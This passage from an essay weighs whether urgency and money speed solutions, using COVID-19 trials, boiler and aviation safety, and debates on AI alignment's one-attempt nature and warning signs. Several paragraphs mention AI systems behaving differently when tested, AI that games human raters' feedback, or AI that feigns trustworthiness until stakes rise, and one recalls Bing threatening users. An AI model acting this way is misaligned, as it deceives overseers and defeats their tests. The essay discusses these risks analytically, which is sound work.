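Bad trials also made good ones harder to run, because every trial uses up patients, staff and supplies. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *COVID-19 Lessons Learned* (2022) concludes that by the time most of the larger, better trials were starting, small ones had already depleted the available patients and hospital capacity. Woodcock called the situation "starvation in the midst of plenty", because trials competed for patients at major medical centres while sick people elsewhere had no trial to join. In terms of the earlier formula, extra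 teams reduced one another's chances of success.

Haste does not always have this effect. Peter Horby, an infectious disease researcher at Oxford, learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 through an existing research network. He spoke to colleagues in Wuhan every day from 2 January and helped them begin a randomised trial that month, according to a case study for REF 2021, Britain's national assessment of university research. He then helped to lead RECOVERY, a British trial that showed in June 2020 that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths among hospital patients and that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, did. RECOVERY, with several thousand patients, had resolved a question that researchers were still working on in more than a hundred smaller trials. Horby moved quickly because he already had the network, contacts and experience before the emergency.

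Trial quality improved in some respects as the pandemic went on. *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics* found that researchers became more likely to register trials in advance and to conceal from participants or staff who was receiving which treatment. The use of randomisation and control groups showed no clear trend.

### When nobody agrees on the problem

COVID-19 researchers at least agreed that they wanted fewer people to die or fall seriously ill, but they measured different things. *Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials* criticises the many trials that did not use death or length of hospital stay as an outcome. Experts published standard lists of outcomes to measure only after the first wave in the northern hemisphere. Small trials can be useful if someone can combine their results, but this is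 much harder when the trials measure different outcomes.

When a problem is less well defined, people may not agree on what would count as a solution. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an example in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He calls an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what people want. MIRI has used the word in a much more demanding sense, for a system that produces good outcomes when it runs. MIRI also wanted to ensure that an AI system would build safe successors, while Christiano would leave that to the system itself and the people around it. A result that solved Christiano's problem could therefore leave much of MIRI's unsolved.

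Without an agreed statement of the problem, a funder can't divide the work among teams, so most of the work stays serial. Teams also can't tell which of their results count as progress, and a funder has no good way to compare p across proposals. More money would then produce more activity, but nobody would know how much closer it had brought a solution.

The economist Robin Hanson concluded that most work on AI risk should wait. In interviews that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised for his *Alignment Newsletter*, Hanson said that research is much more effective once a problem is clear or there is a concrete design to work on. He favoured having perhaps a hundred people pay attention to AI risk and saving the other resources for later. That is reasonable if the problem will become clear by itself as the technology develops. But if clarifying it takes years of research, that research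 has to come first, and having more money later won't shorten it.

### Whether clean problems fall within ten years

Christiano is more hopeful than MIRI, partly because of his experience with algorithms. He told AI Impacts that if someone made up algorithmic problems at random, many would be impossible. Of the rest, many would take a year of effort, and many of those left over would take "10 or a hundred years". He thought people rarely work on a clean problem for ten years and still find it really hard. A clean problem is one that can be stated precisely enough for everyone to recognise a solution.

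Shah summarized this as the claim that clean algorithmic problems are usually solvable within 10 years or provably impossible, which simplifies what Christiano said. Even the simplified claim would help only if people had 10 years. Christiano had often failed at a problem several times and then seen it solved after about 10 years of effort, so he did not infer much from the early failures of alignment research.

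Records of mathematical conjectures seem to contradict him. A conjecture is a precise statement that nobody has yet proved or disproved, so it is about as clean as a problem can be. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, collected 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had settled 60. The simplest model that fitted the data gave each open conjecture about a 1% chance of being settled in any year. That implies an average wait of 100 years and about a 10% chance that a new conjecture will be settled within ten years. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, used a similar list and estimated that it took 117 years for half of the conjectures to be settled, which implies a ten-year chance of about 6%.

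But both lists leave out most of the problems that Christiano had in mind. A conjecture that is proved within a year rarely gets a name or a Wikipedia entry, and both studies warn that their samples are biased in this way. Imagine 1,000 clean problems, of which 950 are solved within a decade and forgotten, while the other 50 stay open for a century and become famous. The lists would contain mainly those 50, even though Christiano would be right about the 1,000 as a whole. Hisano and Sornette also warn that they can't draw a firm conclusion, because they had too little data and the number of mathematicians grew too much over the period it covers.

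The lists show that clean problems can stay unsolved for a very long time even when talented people work on them. P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve, dates from 1971 and was still open in 2024. Christiano named factoring, which means splitting a large number into primes, as an exception because researchers had spent decades gradually improving their methods. His claim applies best to a problem that few people have tried. Once many capable people have spent ten years on a problem without success, it is probably more like the famous conjectures.

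AI is now making the old waiting times a poor guide to future ones. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models solved more than half the problems in First Proof, a set of questions from mathematicians' own research. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 named open problems, at least 68 of them from before 1990, in papers whose authors had made substantial use of AI. A language model sorted the problems by what the authors reported, and labelled 103 as still open and 93 as partly resolved. Authors are more likely to write a paper when they succeed, so these figures are weak evidence of how often AI solves open problems.

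Shah agreed with Christiano about clean problems but denied that AI risk is one of them. Nobody has stated the problem formally without relying on intuitive ideas such as an AI system "trying" to do something, so he expected it to be messier and perhaps take longer to solve. The mathematical record supports his distinction, because mathematicians can check a proof regardless of who or what produced it, while nobody has an equivalent test for whether a very capable AI system is aligned.

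Christiano had considered the possibility that alignment is messy, but it worried him less. He thought messy problems were less likely to be impossible and more likely to require many separate pieces of work. In Shah's summary, these tend to be relatively easy tasks on a long list. If that is right, alignment has a large w and a small s, and a late influx of money and people could help a great deal. If alignment is messy because researchers do not yet know what to put on the list, most of the new people would have to wait while a few worked that out.

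## Learning from failure, and problems that allow one attempt

Engineers usually build something before they have a complete theory of it, see how it fails, work out why and change the design. The method suits messy problems, because engineers learn from each failure what to work on next. It also explains much of the confidence behind the urgency thesis. People who have watched cars and aircraft become safer this way expect the same of the next dangerous technology.

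### Steam boilers

High-pressure steam engines transformed industry and transport in the first half of the nineteenth century, but their boilers often exploded. Nancy Leveson (1994), who studies accidents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), drew a parallel with software in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*. She pointed out that the computers then taking control of dangerous systems were not the first risky new technology.

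As Leveson wrote in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), engineers quickly learned a great deal about heat, the strength of materials and the action of steam in the cylinder, but they knew much less about how pressure built up in boilers, how corrosion affected them, or why they exploded. They added safety devices, which failed because nobody fully understood what happened inside the boiler. Well after the middle of the nineteenth century, engineers finally understood this well enough to introduce procedures that cut accidents rapidly.

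The historian Louis Hunter estimated that explosions on American steamboats killed some 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. One popular theory was that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen blew up. After an explosion killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers burst test boilers in a quarry, disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure. The institute published the report in instalments in its own journal but printed only 500 separate copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it. Confusion about the causes lasted at least until 1849, when the Patent Office circulated long extracts from the report.

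Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, compared explosions on the western rivers with the distance that passengers and crew travelled. The table averages their yearly rates:

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1830–34 | 33 | 332 |
| 1835–39 | 21 | 252 |
| 1840–44 | 10 | 72 |
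| 1845–49 | 9 | 82 |
| 1850–54 | 6 | 82 |
| 1855–59 | 2 | 26 |

These figures complicate Leveson's account. The explosion rate had fallen by about four-fifths before Congress passed the first law that clearly reduced it, in 1852, and before most boatmen had a sound theory of why boilers exploded. Langlois and colleagues give much of the credit to craftsmen who made many small improvements. Crews knew from experience that explosions tended to follow low water, though they could not explain why. Most explosions happened at or near docks, where the pumps that fed the boiler stopped because they ran off the main drive shaft. A new kind of pump kept the boiler full while the boat stood still.

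So people can learn from failures without a theory, if the failures are frequent enough to show a pattern. But the learning took decades, and traffic grew faster than safety improved. The same figures imply that deaths rose from about 30 in 1825 to about 256 in 1850. Part of the delay was political. France set boiler standards early, while Britain rejected a steamboat safety bill in 1817 and did not regulate until 1852, according to Fressoz's *Political economy of safety standards*.

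Boilers on land were hard to learn from too. Edward Marten, an engineer at a British boiler insurance company, compiled records of 1,046 explosions that had killed 4,076 people, but in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) he could not classify the causes of 397 of the explosions. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code in 1915, more than a century after high-pressure engines came into use and ten years after an explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people. Catastrophic explosions are now extremely rare, as Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) notes.

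### Airliners

Civil aviation is probably the best example of learning from failure. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. By this measure, flying had become about 39 times safer.

The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, shows how learning from failure works and how it can go wrong. In January 1954, less than two years after Comets began carrying passengers, one broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline grounded its fleet, and engineers made dozens of changes to address the causes they thought most likely, such as fire. Comets began flying again in late March, and a second one broke up about two weeks later. Investigators then put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the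 pressure inside to imitate flights, until the metal split from fatigue. A redesigned version entered service in 1958.

For this method to make a technology safe, four conditions have to hold:

- *People can see the failure.* Nobody overlooks a missing airliner, but slow poisoning or a hidden software fault can escape notice for years.
- *Enough survives for someone to try again.* The Comet's passengers died, but the manufacturer, the investigators and the rest of the industry did not.
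- *Investigators can find the cause.* The first round of changes to the Comet failed because the engineers had guessed wrong.
- *There is time to change the design before the next serious failure, and people use it.* After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people, Boeing soon knew that its flight-control software had played a part. The other aircraft kept flying while the company worked on a fix, and a second crash killed 157 people less than five months later.

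### Disasters that nobody can learn from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument about what happens when the second condition fails. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. Bostrom argued that people cannot use trial and error on such a risk: "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." They have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before it ever happens.

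Bostrom added that habits and institutions may be a poor guide to extinction risks. People learned to deal with fires, floods, epidemics and wars by going through many of them, and even the worst left most of humanity alive. People have had no such practice with extinction, so they may not fear it enough.

His first man-made example is the Trinity test of 1945. Some of the scientists had worried that an atomic explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. They could not settle this by trying it, so they did calculations, which correctly indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. But in 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released about 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Calculation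 can replace trial and error where the theory is good, but people may discover a gap in the theory only by running the test.

Bostrom's argument applies to the final disaster, and people may still be able to learn from smaller ones. A threat of extinction also doesn't always leave people with a single attempt. If astronomers saw a large asteroid decades ahead, engineers could send one mission to deflect it, study the result and send another. The number of attempts would depend on how much they could do before it arrived. They can also practise on harmless asteroids, as NASA did in 2022 when it crashed a probe into one and changed its orbit. One-attempt problems are a narrower category, in which a first serious failure removes the chance to try again.

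### Ways for the cycle to break down

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that people will probably survive if they can see the problems with AI systems and fix them one after another. He concluded that researchers who want to improve the odds should concentrate on cases where this process fails. He described several ways repeated design and testing could fail for AI alignment, including some that don't involve a sudden catastrophe.

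If AI systems became much more capable in a single jump, for example, developers would have to get the first system after the jump right with little relevant experience.

Developers might also remove the signs of a problem without fixing it. Wentworth imagines a software executive who rewards programmers when fewer error messages appear on a dashboard. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors, so customers have as much trouble as before and the executive knows less about it. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train an AI system on people's ratings of its behaviour, has the same flaw, because it rewards behaviour that looks good, including bad behaviour that raters fail to notice. He concedes that companies hide problems from themselves all the time without ending the world, but argues that twentieth-century organisations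 were not powerful enough for their hidden mistakes to kill everyone.

In the third case, people don't know what to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. It works perfectly, and the plans spread around the world, but nobody has asked whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. More tests of its power output would not lead anyone to ask. An adviser may not help either. A medieval lord who had never heard of gunpowder would struggle to judge between one adviser who said the powder would explode and another who said it let people see distant places, and he could find out directly only by having some made.

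Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, whose effects on health appeared only after decades of widespread use. This is less convincing than his invented cases, because some experts knew what to look for. Five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of poisoning from the lead additive in 1924, and in 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from exhausts would build up slowly in cities. But laboratory tests could not quickly prove such warnings right, and the companies selling the additive had a strong incentive to wait for proof. The United States did not begin to phase out leaded petrol until the 1970s.

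Wentworth's advice concerns where researchers should put their effort, and it can be sound even if the failures he describes are unlikely. His optimism about the alternative is also questionable, because people can understand a problem and still take decades to act on it, as they did with boilers. Rohin Shah expects that researchers can work on most AI safety problems iteratively.

### Yudkowsky's argument from space probes

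Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who criticised Nate Silver's six-stage forecast, makes the most forceful case that alignment is a one-attempt problem. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) takes its main examples from space. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than people.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Nobody could go and repair it, but its designers had foreseen such trouble and made it able to receive new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that aimed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

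Yudkowsky argues that a repair mechanism can itself fail. An aeroplane still has weight while its wings hold it up, and it will fall if they stop working. Similarly, the radio link made some repairs possible, but the lander was still millions of miles away, and a fault in the link itself could not be repaired through the link. Anyone who relies on being able to correct an AI system later has to consider faults that would disable the means of correction.

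Viking 1 illustrates that weakness better than it illustrates a failed mission, because the lander had worked for many times the 90 days NASA planned.

NASA approved Mars Observer in 1984, spent $813 million on the mission and launched it in September 1992. The spacecraft fell silent 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best explanation is that fuel and oxidiser leaked through a valve, collected in the pipes during the long flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes, a thorough knowledge of the physics and years to prepare, but it could not reproduce 11 months of weightless flight on the ground.

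NASA was able to try again after losing Mars Observer. Mars Global Surveyor, which carried copies of several of the lost instruments, reached Mars in 1997 and worked for nine years. Yudkowsky accepts that Mars Observer was a one-attempt project only for the people who had staked their careers on it. He argues that a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody to make another attempt.

Yudkowsky thinks the gap between testing and use would also be far wider for AI than it was for Mars Observer. Researchers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and would then have to apply what they learned to systems that could. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. A thief who understood the situation would return the ten dollars. He claims that experiments on weaker AI will not teach people enough, not that they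 are useless.

Yudkowsky thinks careful engineers succeed partly by turning down projects far beyond their understanding. An aerospace engineer could not use NASA's procedures to make a contagious virus that safely reversed ageing, because those procedures are for making a sound design work, and nobody has a sound design for such a virus. He thinks the same is true of superintelligence.

### Degrees of failure

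Several commenters on the essay accepted that some failures would be final but disagreed about what this implies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposed treating "first" as a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit faces conditions that no earlier rocket has faced. A space capsule identical to ten that have flown safely hardly counts as a first attempt, even if it carries new astronauts.

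Failures differ in severity too, and a little algebra shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each attempt has a probability p of success, and that each failure has a probability c of ending all further attempts. If people can otherwise keep trying, the chance P that they eventually succeed is the chance of success now plus the chance of surviving a failure and succeeding later:

P = p + (1 − p)(1 − c)P

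which gives

P = p / (p + (1 − p)c)

If each attempt at a problem has a 20% chance of success, and people try again after any failure that isn't final, the chance of eventually solving it depends on how many failures are final. It is 20% if every failure is final, 33% if half are, 71% if one in ten is, and 96% if one in a hundred is.

The formula leaves out learning, which would raise p after each failure. But it also assumes that people notice every failure, that they have time for another attempt, and that c doesn't grow. With AI, c would probably grow, since a more capable system could do more damage and might be harder to stop. A survivable incident that reveals a larger danger, often called a warning shot, helps only if people change what they do in response.

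The danger also grows if several critical attempts must all succeed. Kokotajlo guessed that people would have about a two-in-three chance of passing a single one if the only other difficulty were ordinary overconfidence. At those odds, the chance of passing two independent attempts would be about 44%. He expects more than one, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. After also accounting for competition between companies, secrecy and a poor understanding of how AI works, he put the chance of failure on the current course at 80% or 90%. These are personal judgements, and he thinks the overall risk is lower because governments might agree on good rules.

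Kokotajlo's proposals follow from his distinction. Realistic tests would provide some experience before a dangerous attempt, and monitoring and backup systems would make a failure less likely to be irreversible.

### How much weaker systems can teach

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher who also commented on Yudkowsky's essay, thinks that preparing with weaker AI could substantially change the risk from stronger AI. Researchers can study how weaker systems go wrong, strengthen society's defences and use the systems themselves for safety research. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time and how closely the stronger systems resemble the weaker ones. Marks accepts that there will be critical attempts, but he objects that Yudkowsky says little about the most plausible reasons for expecting such preparation to work.

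Another commenter gave an example of when small-scale tests would not help. If people feared that a nuclear bomb of a certain size would ignite the atmosphere, they would learn little by testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, and so on, because each safe test would show only that a bomb of that size was safe. Small-scale tests are informative when the cause of failure is already present at a small scale, as it was when the Franklin Institute burst boilers in its quarry.

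Kokotajlo noted that an AI system may recognise a test and behave differently during it, a problem engineers rarely face. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a partial precedent. The company sold millions with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution until they were over. Researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect a test. They could do this safely because a polluting car does little harm during a road test. A test realistic enough to convince a very capable AI system might give it a real chance to do harm.

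### First attempts that worked

Some first attempts succeed. Viking 1 landed on Mars on NASA's first attempt. One commenter, a former aerospace engineer, pointed out that about half of the early cubesats, small satellites that student teams often built, failed at launch or within days. The rest survived, though putting a small satellite into orbit on someone else's rocket is one of the easier tasks in space.

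The James Webb Space Telescope had to unfold itself on the way to a position 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where no astronaut could repair it. NASA counted 344 single points of failure, any one of which could have ruined the mission. The telescope launched in December 2021, unfolded as planned and worked. By contrast, the Hubble telescope reached orbit in 1990 with a misshapen mirror, and astronauts corrected its optics in 1993.

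Webb shows that careful people can get a complicated machine right the first time, but the way they did it offers little support for the urgency thesis. Early plans called for a launch in 2007 at a cost of about $1 billion. The telescope launched 14 years later and cost about $10 billion, partly because tests kept revealing faults. In 2018, for instance, engineers found that screws and washers had come loose during a test that simulated launch noise. NASA could delay the launch until it had fixed the faults, but people racing against a deadline or a competitor might have gone ahead.

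### Could be hard, or is hard

Yudkowsky also cites France's defeat in 1940. France had built the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, and got no second chance when Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest. One commenter replied that Germany also had only one attempt, and its plan worked. Having a single attempt makes a mistake more serious, but does not by itself make one likely. A first-time parachutist gets no second try if the parachute fails, yet nearly all land safely because other people have already worked out how to jump safely.

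Another commenter objected that the essay shows only that alignment could be extremely hard, a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's view that developers using anything like present methods would fail. A defender replied that Yudkowsky's reasons for the stronger view are in other writings, and that this essay was meant to show only that there would be no second chance. The reply is fair, but it leaves the main disagreement open. Yudkowsky and Marks both expect researchers to learn something from weaker systems, and both accept that some failures would be final. They disagree about whether researchers can learn enough before such a failure, and neither has a measurement that would settle it.

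## Whether danger is recognised in time to act

Early experience with a danger helps only if people still have time to use what they learn from it. For urgency to lead to a solution, the following has to hold:

L > A + S + D

L is the lead time, from the first clear sign of the danger to the point of no return. A is the time people take to agree to act, S the time to find a solution, and D the time to put it to use. Requiring A + S + D to fit within L is slightly too strict, because people can do some of the work in parallel, as Operation Warp Speed did, though less of it when the problem is novel.

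### The United States in early 2020

Chinese health officials reported a cluster of respiratory infections on 31 December 2019. Suppose the United States aimed to find and isolate infected people before the new virus began to spread within the country. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) dates the first known cases of such spread to late February. If the point of no return was 26 February, L was 57 days. The first American COVID-19 law took effect on 6 March, 66 days after the Chinese report. If A was 66 days, the United States missed the deadline even if S and D were zero.

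Health agencies could act without waiting for Congress. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) activated its emergency response structure on 7 January, which makes A only 7 days and leaves 50 days for everything else. The CDC soon had a test, but the kits it sent to state laboratories in early February were faulty, and most of those laboratories could not test anyone until about the end of the month. By then the virus was spreading, and had probably been spreading for weeks before anyone noticed.

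L also depends on which sign people count as clear. Experts had warned for years that a coronavirus might cause a pandemic, so governments had plenty of time if L is counted from those warnings. But early signs are more often wrong. In 1976 the United States vaccinated over 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread, and stopped after some of them developed a rare form of paralysis. Officials therefore have a reason to wait for better evidence, though the time they spend waiting becomes part of A.

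### How dangers reach the public agenda

Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the best-known account of how governments start to act on a problem. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems, proposed policies and political conditions develop largely independently, and that governments act when someone brings the three together, often during a brief window after a major event.

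Kingdon called such occasions focusing events, and Thomas Birkland made the idea precise enough to test. In *After Disaster*, Birkland examined the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 is a good example. Congress had been deadlocked over oil pollution for years but passed a major law the year after the spill.

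Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which disasters will have this effect. Many bring a burst of news coverage but no new policy. American school shootings get enormous attention, but rival groups then compete to define the problem, and laws often stay as they are. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) reports that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after an event. Later research reviewed by DeLeo and colleagues suggests that governments usually act after several events and seldom after just one.

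Slow dangers do not fit the definition well. COVID-19 was rare and harmful, but it was neither sudden nor local, and American officials knew about it before most of the public did. It still came to dominate the agenda once people were falling ill. Congress had passed 11 laws in response by mid-August 2020, but DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws were meant to limit the damage from this pandemic and did little to prevent another.

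Public attention also fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. Experts worry about a problem while the public ignores it, until an event causes alarm and a burst of confidence that society can fix it. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, lose interest, and move on to another problem. If Downs is right, a problem that takes ten years to solve will outlast the alarm that started the work. He added that agencies and programmes set up during the alarm usually survive it, as the enlarged National Cancer Institute did after 1971. A short period of attention can therefore lead to years of funded research if people use it to set up permanent agencies or programmes.

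A near miss can make people less cautious, even though it reveals a danger without doing the damage. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of an uncrewed space mission. They rated a manager whose mission was saved only by luck almost as highly as one whose mission went smoothly, and well above one who made the same decisions and failed. In later experiments, people who learned that earlier hurricanes had spared their home were less inclined to protect themselves from the next one. This changed when the scenario emphasised how close an earlier storm had come to doing serious harm.

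Hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several early flights, which gave NASA years of warning. But the shuttle came back each time, which made the danger seem smaller, and managers came to regard the damage as acceptable. In January 1986 a seal failed and *Challenger* broke up, killing all seven people on board.

### Yudkowsky's argument that there is no fire alarm

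Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* that people waiting for a clear sign about AI will never get one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do.

In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in questionnaires in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When students sat in groups of three, someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups. If they had acted independently and at the same rate as students who were alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it.

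Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so each person acts calm while checking how the others react, and sees only calm faces. A fire alarm solves this even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke. Everyone hears it and knows everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He thinks many people who say it is too early to work on AI alignment are waiting for a similar signal.

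He argues partly from history that it will not come. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and in 1942 he produced one. If the people closest to success could not predict it, outsiders had even less chance. A commenter compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected wait before every roll, including the last, is 20 rolls, so even a perfectly accurate forecaster would see no sign that the end was near.

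Yudkowsky also doubted that confident forecasts about AGI rested on much thought. At a conference where most of a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He also cited a survey that asked some researchers when machines would have an even chance of being able to do every occupation, and others when they would have the same chance of being able to do every task. The first group said 121 years and the second said 44. A commenter offered a less embarrassing explanation for the gap. The first group had already given dates for individual jobs, and may have made the last date later to be consistent.

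According to him, leading scientists said they would believe AGI was close once they could see how to build it, once their own work stopped feeling difficult, or once AI impressed them in conversation as a person would. He thought all of these signs would come too late to be useful. He added that nobody had described a signal, argued convincingly for how much time it would leave, and said which work should wait until it appeared.

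In 1939, experts disagreed about how likely a nuclear chain reaction was, but some of them acted anyway, and the government eventually followed. Leo Szilard later recalled that when Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, about 10%, the physicist Isidor Rabi answered that 10% was not remote if people might die of it. Szilard was worried enough to help warn President Roosevelt that year.

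### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay. But in *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) disputed his account of fire alarms, because people often ignore them. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. When a Woolworths shop in Manchester caught fire in 1979, ten people died, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks alarms work mainly by waking people, alerting those who can't see the fire, and giving institutions such as schools a rule they can enforce.

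She also thought the experiment was weaker evidence than it looked. It showed that groups and individuals behave differently, but not which of them is wrong, and the groups were right that there was no fire. Most students who stayed said they had taken the smoke for something harmless, such as steam. Two thought it was a truth gas meant to make them answer honestly, and seemed unconcerned. Embarrassment also does not explain an earlier experiment, in which people who heard someone having a seizure were slower to help if they believed others could hear it too, even though nobody could see them.

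Grace suggests instead that concern grows gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another agrees, and a third gets up to look. Each makes it easier for the next to speak. She thought scientists had become worried about damage to the ozone layer and about early genetic engineering in roughly this way, with no single moment that convinced everybody.

The disagreement is mostly about A. Yudkowsky expects people to go on disagreeing until L has run out. Grace expects agreement to come gradually, but she does not say it will come in time, and in a footnote she suspects that for AI it will come too late. Her account better describes how people came to worry about other dangers, but it gives no reason to think that people agree sooner when a danger is closer than they realise.

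Her most useful point is that people build fire alarms. They could choose measurable warning signs for AI in advance, persuade respected authorities to endorse them, and agree on what to do if each one appears. A company could also give someone the power to halt a project, much as a fire warden can order people out of a building. People find it easier to write a cautious rule long before an emergency, when it doesn't make them look frightened. Such a rule could make A much shorter, but not S, provided that people don't reopen the argument when the sign appears.

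### Warning shots

Many people expect a warning shot, a limited and survivable AI disaster, to produce the agreement that arguments have not. *Warning shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the case with a first-person example of knowing that an unhealthy diet was risky but changing it only after a bad blood test. Governments have often behaved similarly, tightening aviation security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and oil pollution rules after the Exxon Valdez spill.

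*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) sets out what such an event would need in order to work. It would have to happen early enough, and be vivid, sudden and surprising. People would have to blame AI for it and want AI development restrained as a result, and somebody would need to have a suitable policy ready. The likely candidates each fail somewhere:

- Investigators might never establish that AI had helped someone create a pandemic, since they still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Governments might also want more AI to help fight the disease.
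- A cyberattack on power or water supplies would be easier to connect to AI, but the natural response is to buy AI for defence.
- Armed robots are frightening, but armies have introduced them gradually. In April 2026 Ukraine captured a position using only uncrewed machines, and most of the world hardly noticed.

People also have to agree that an event was a warning, because behaviour that alarms one person can look like a minor bug to another. After Microsoft's chatbot Bing threatened users in 2023, the writer Gwern Branwen wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", in a comment quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*.

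Even an undisputed warning may not help people who are unprepared. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA could find and correct the fault because its engineers understood the spacecraft and were already close to having one that worked. Researchers have no comparable understanding of why an AI system misbehaves.

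David Krueger, an AI researcher and former Cambridge professor who helped to establish Britain's AI Safety Institute, argued in 2026 that governments do not need a disaster to make them act. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger considers human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. But Krueger has seen concern grow for more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. He thinks most people are inattentive or misinformed rather than indifferent, so job losses, minor incidents or public statements by experts might be enough to persuade them.

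Krueger also rejects the usual comparisons with past disasters. Politicians could delay acting on most of those without clearly risking their own lives. An AI disaster could kill them along with everyone else, and he expects leaders who understand this to treat the risk as seriously as a possible war. He points out that governments grasped what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had exploded one.

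That example supports only half of his argument. The American government did little for two years after Szilard and Einstein's warning, then responded by building the bomb. After the war the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but they never agreed on how. Leaders who recognise that a technology is dangerous may decide they need to have it first. Krueger's evidence that concern is rising suggests that A is shorter than Yudkowsky feared, though Krueger concedes that it may not be short enough.

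### Warnings before COVID-19

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna (2020) argued that COVID-19 offered opportunities to learn from experience, notice warning signs and agree that there was a problem, and that most institutions wasted them. Krakovna applied this to a gradual arrival of advanced AI, which people often assume would be safer than a sudden one because it would allow time for these same opportunities.

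Governments had dealt with SARS, a related disease, in 2003, but some of what they learned did not apply to Covid-19, which people could spread without feeling ill. Western countries had at least a month's warning while it spread in China, and most did not use that time to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, people were dismissing the virus as no worse than flu. Playing down the danger looked prudent compared with calling for early action, which looked like panic.

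Governments failed here to prepare for a familiar danger whose precautions were cheap and well known, so S was close to zero for much of what they needed to do. Their failure is a bad sign for AI, where people disagree about the danger and nobody has a proven remedy.

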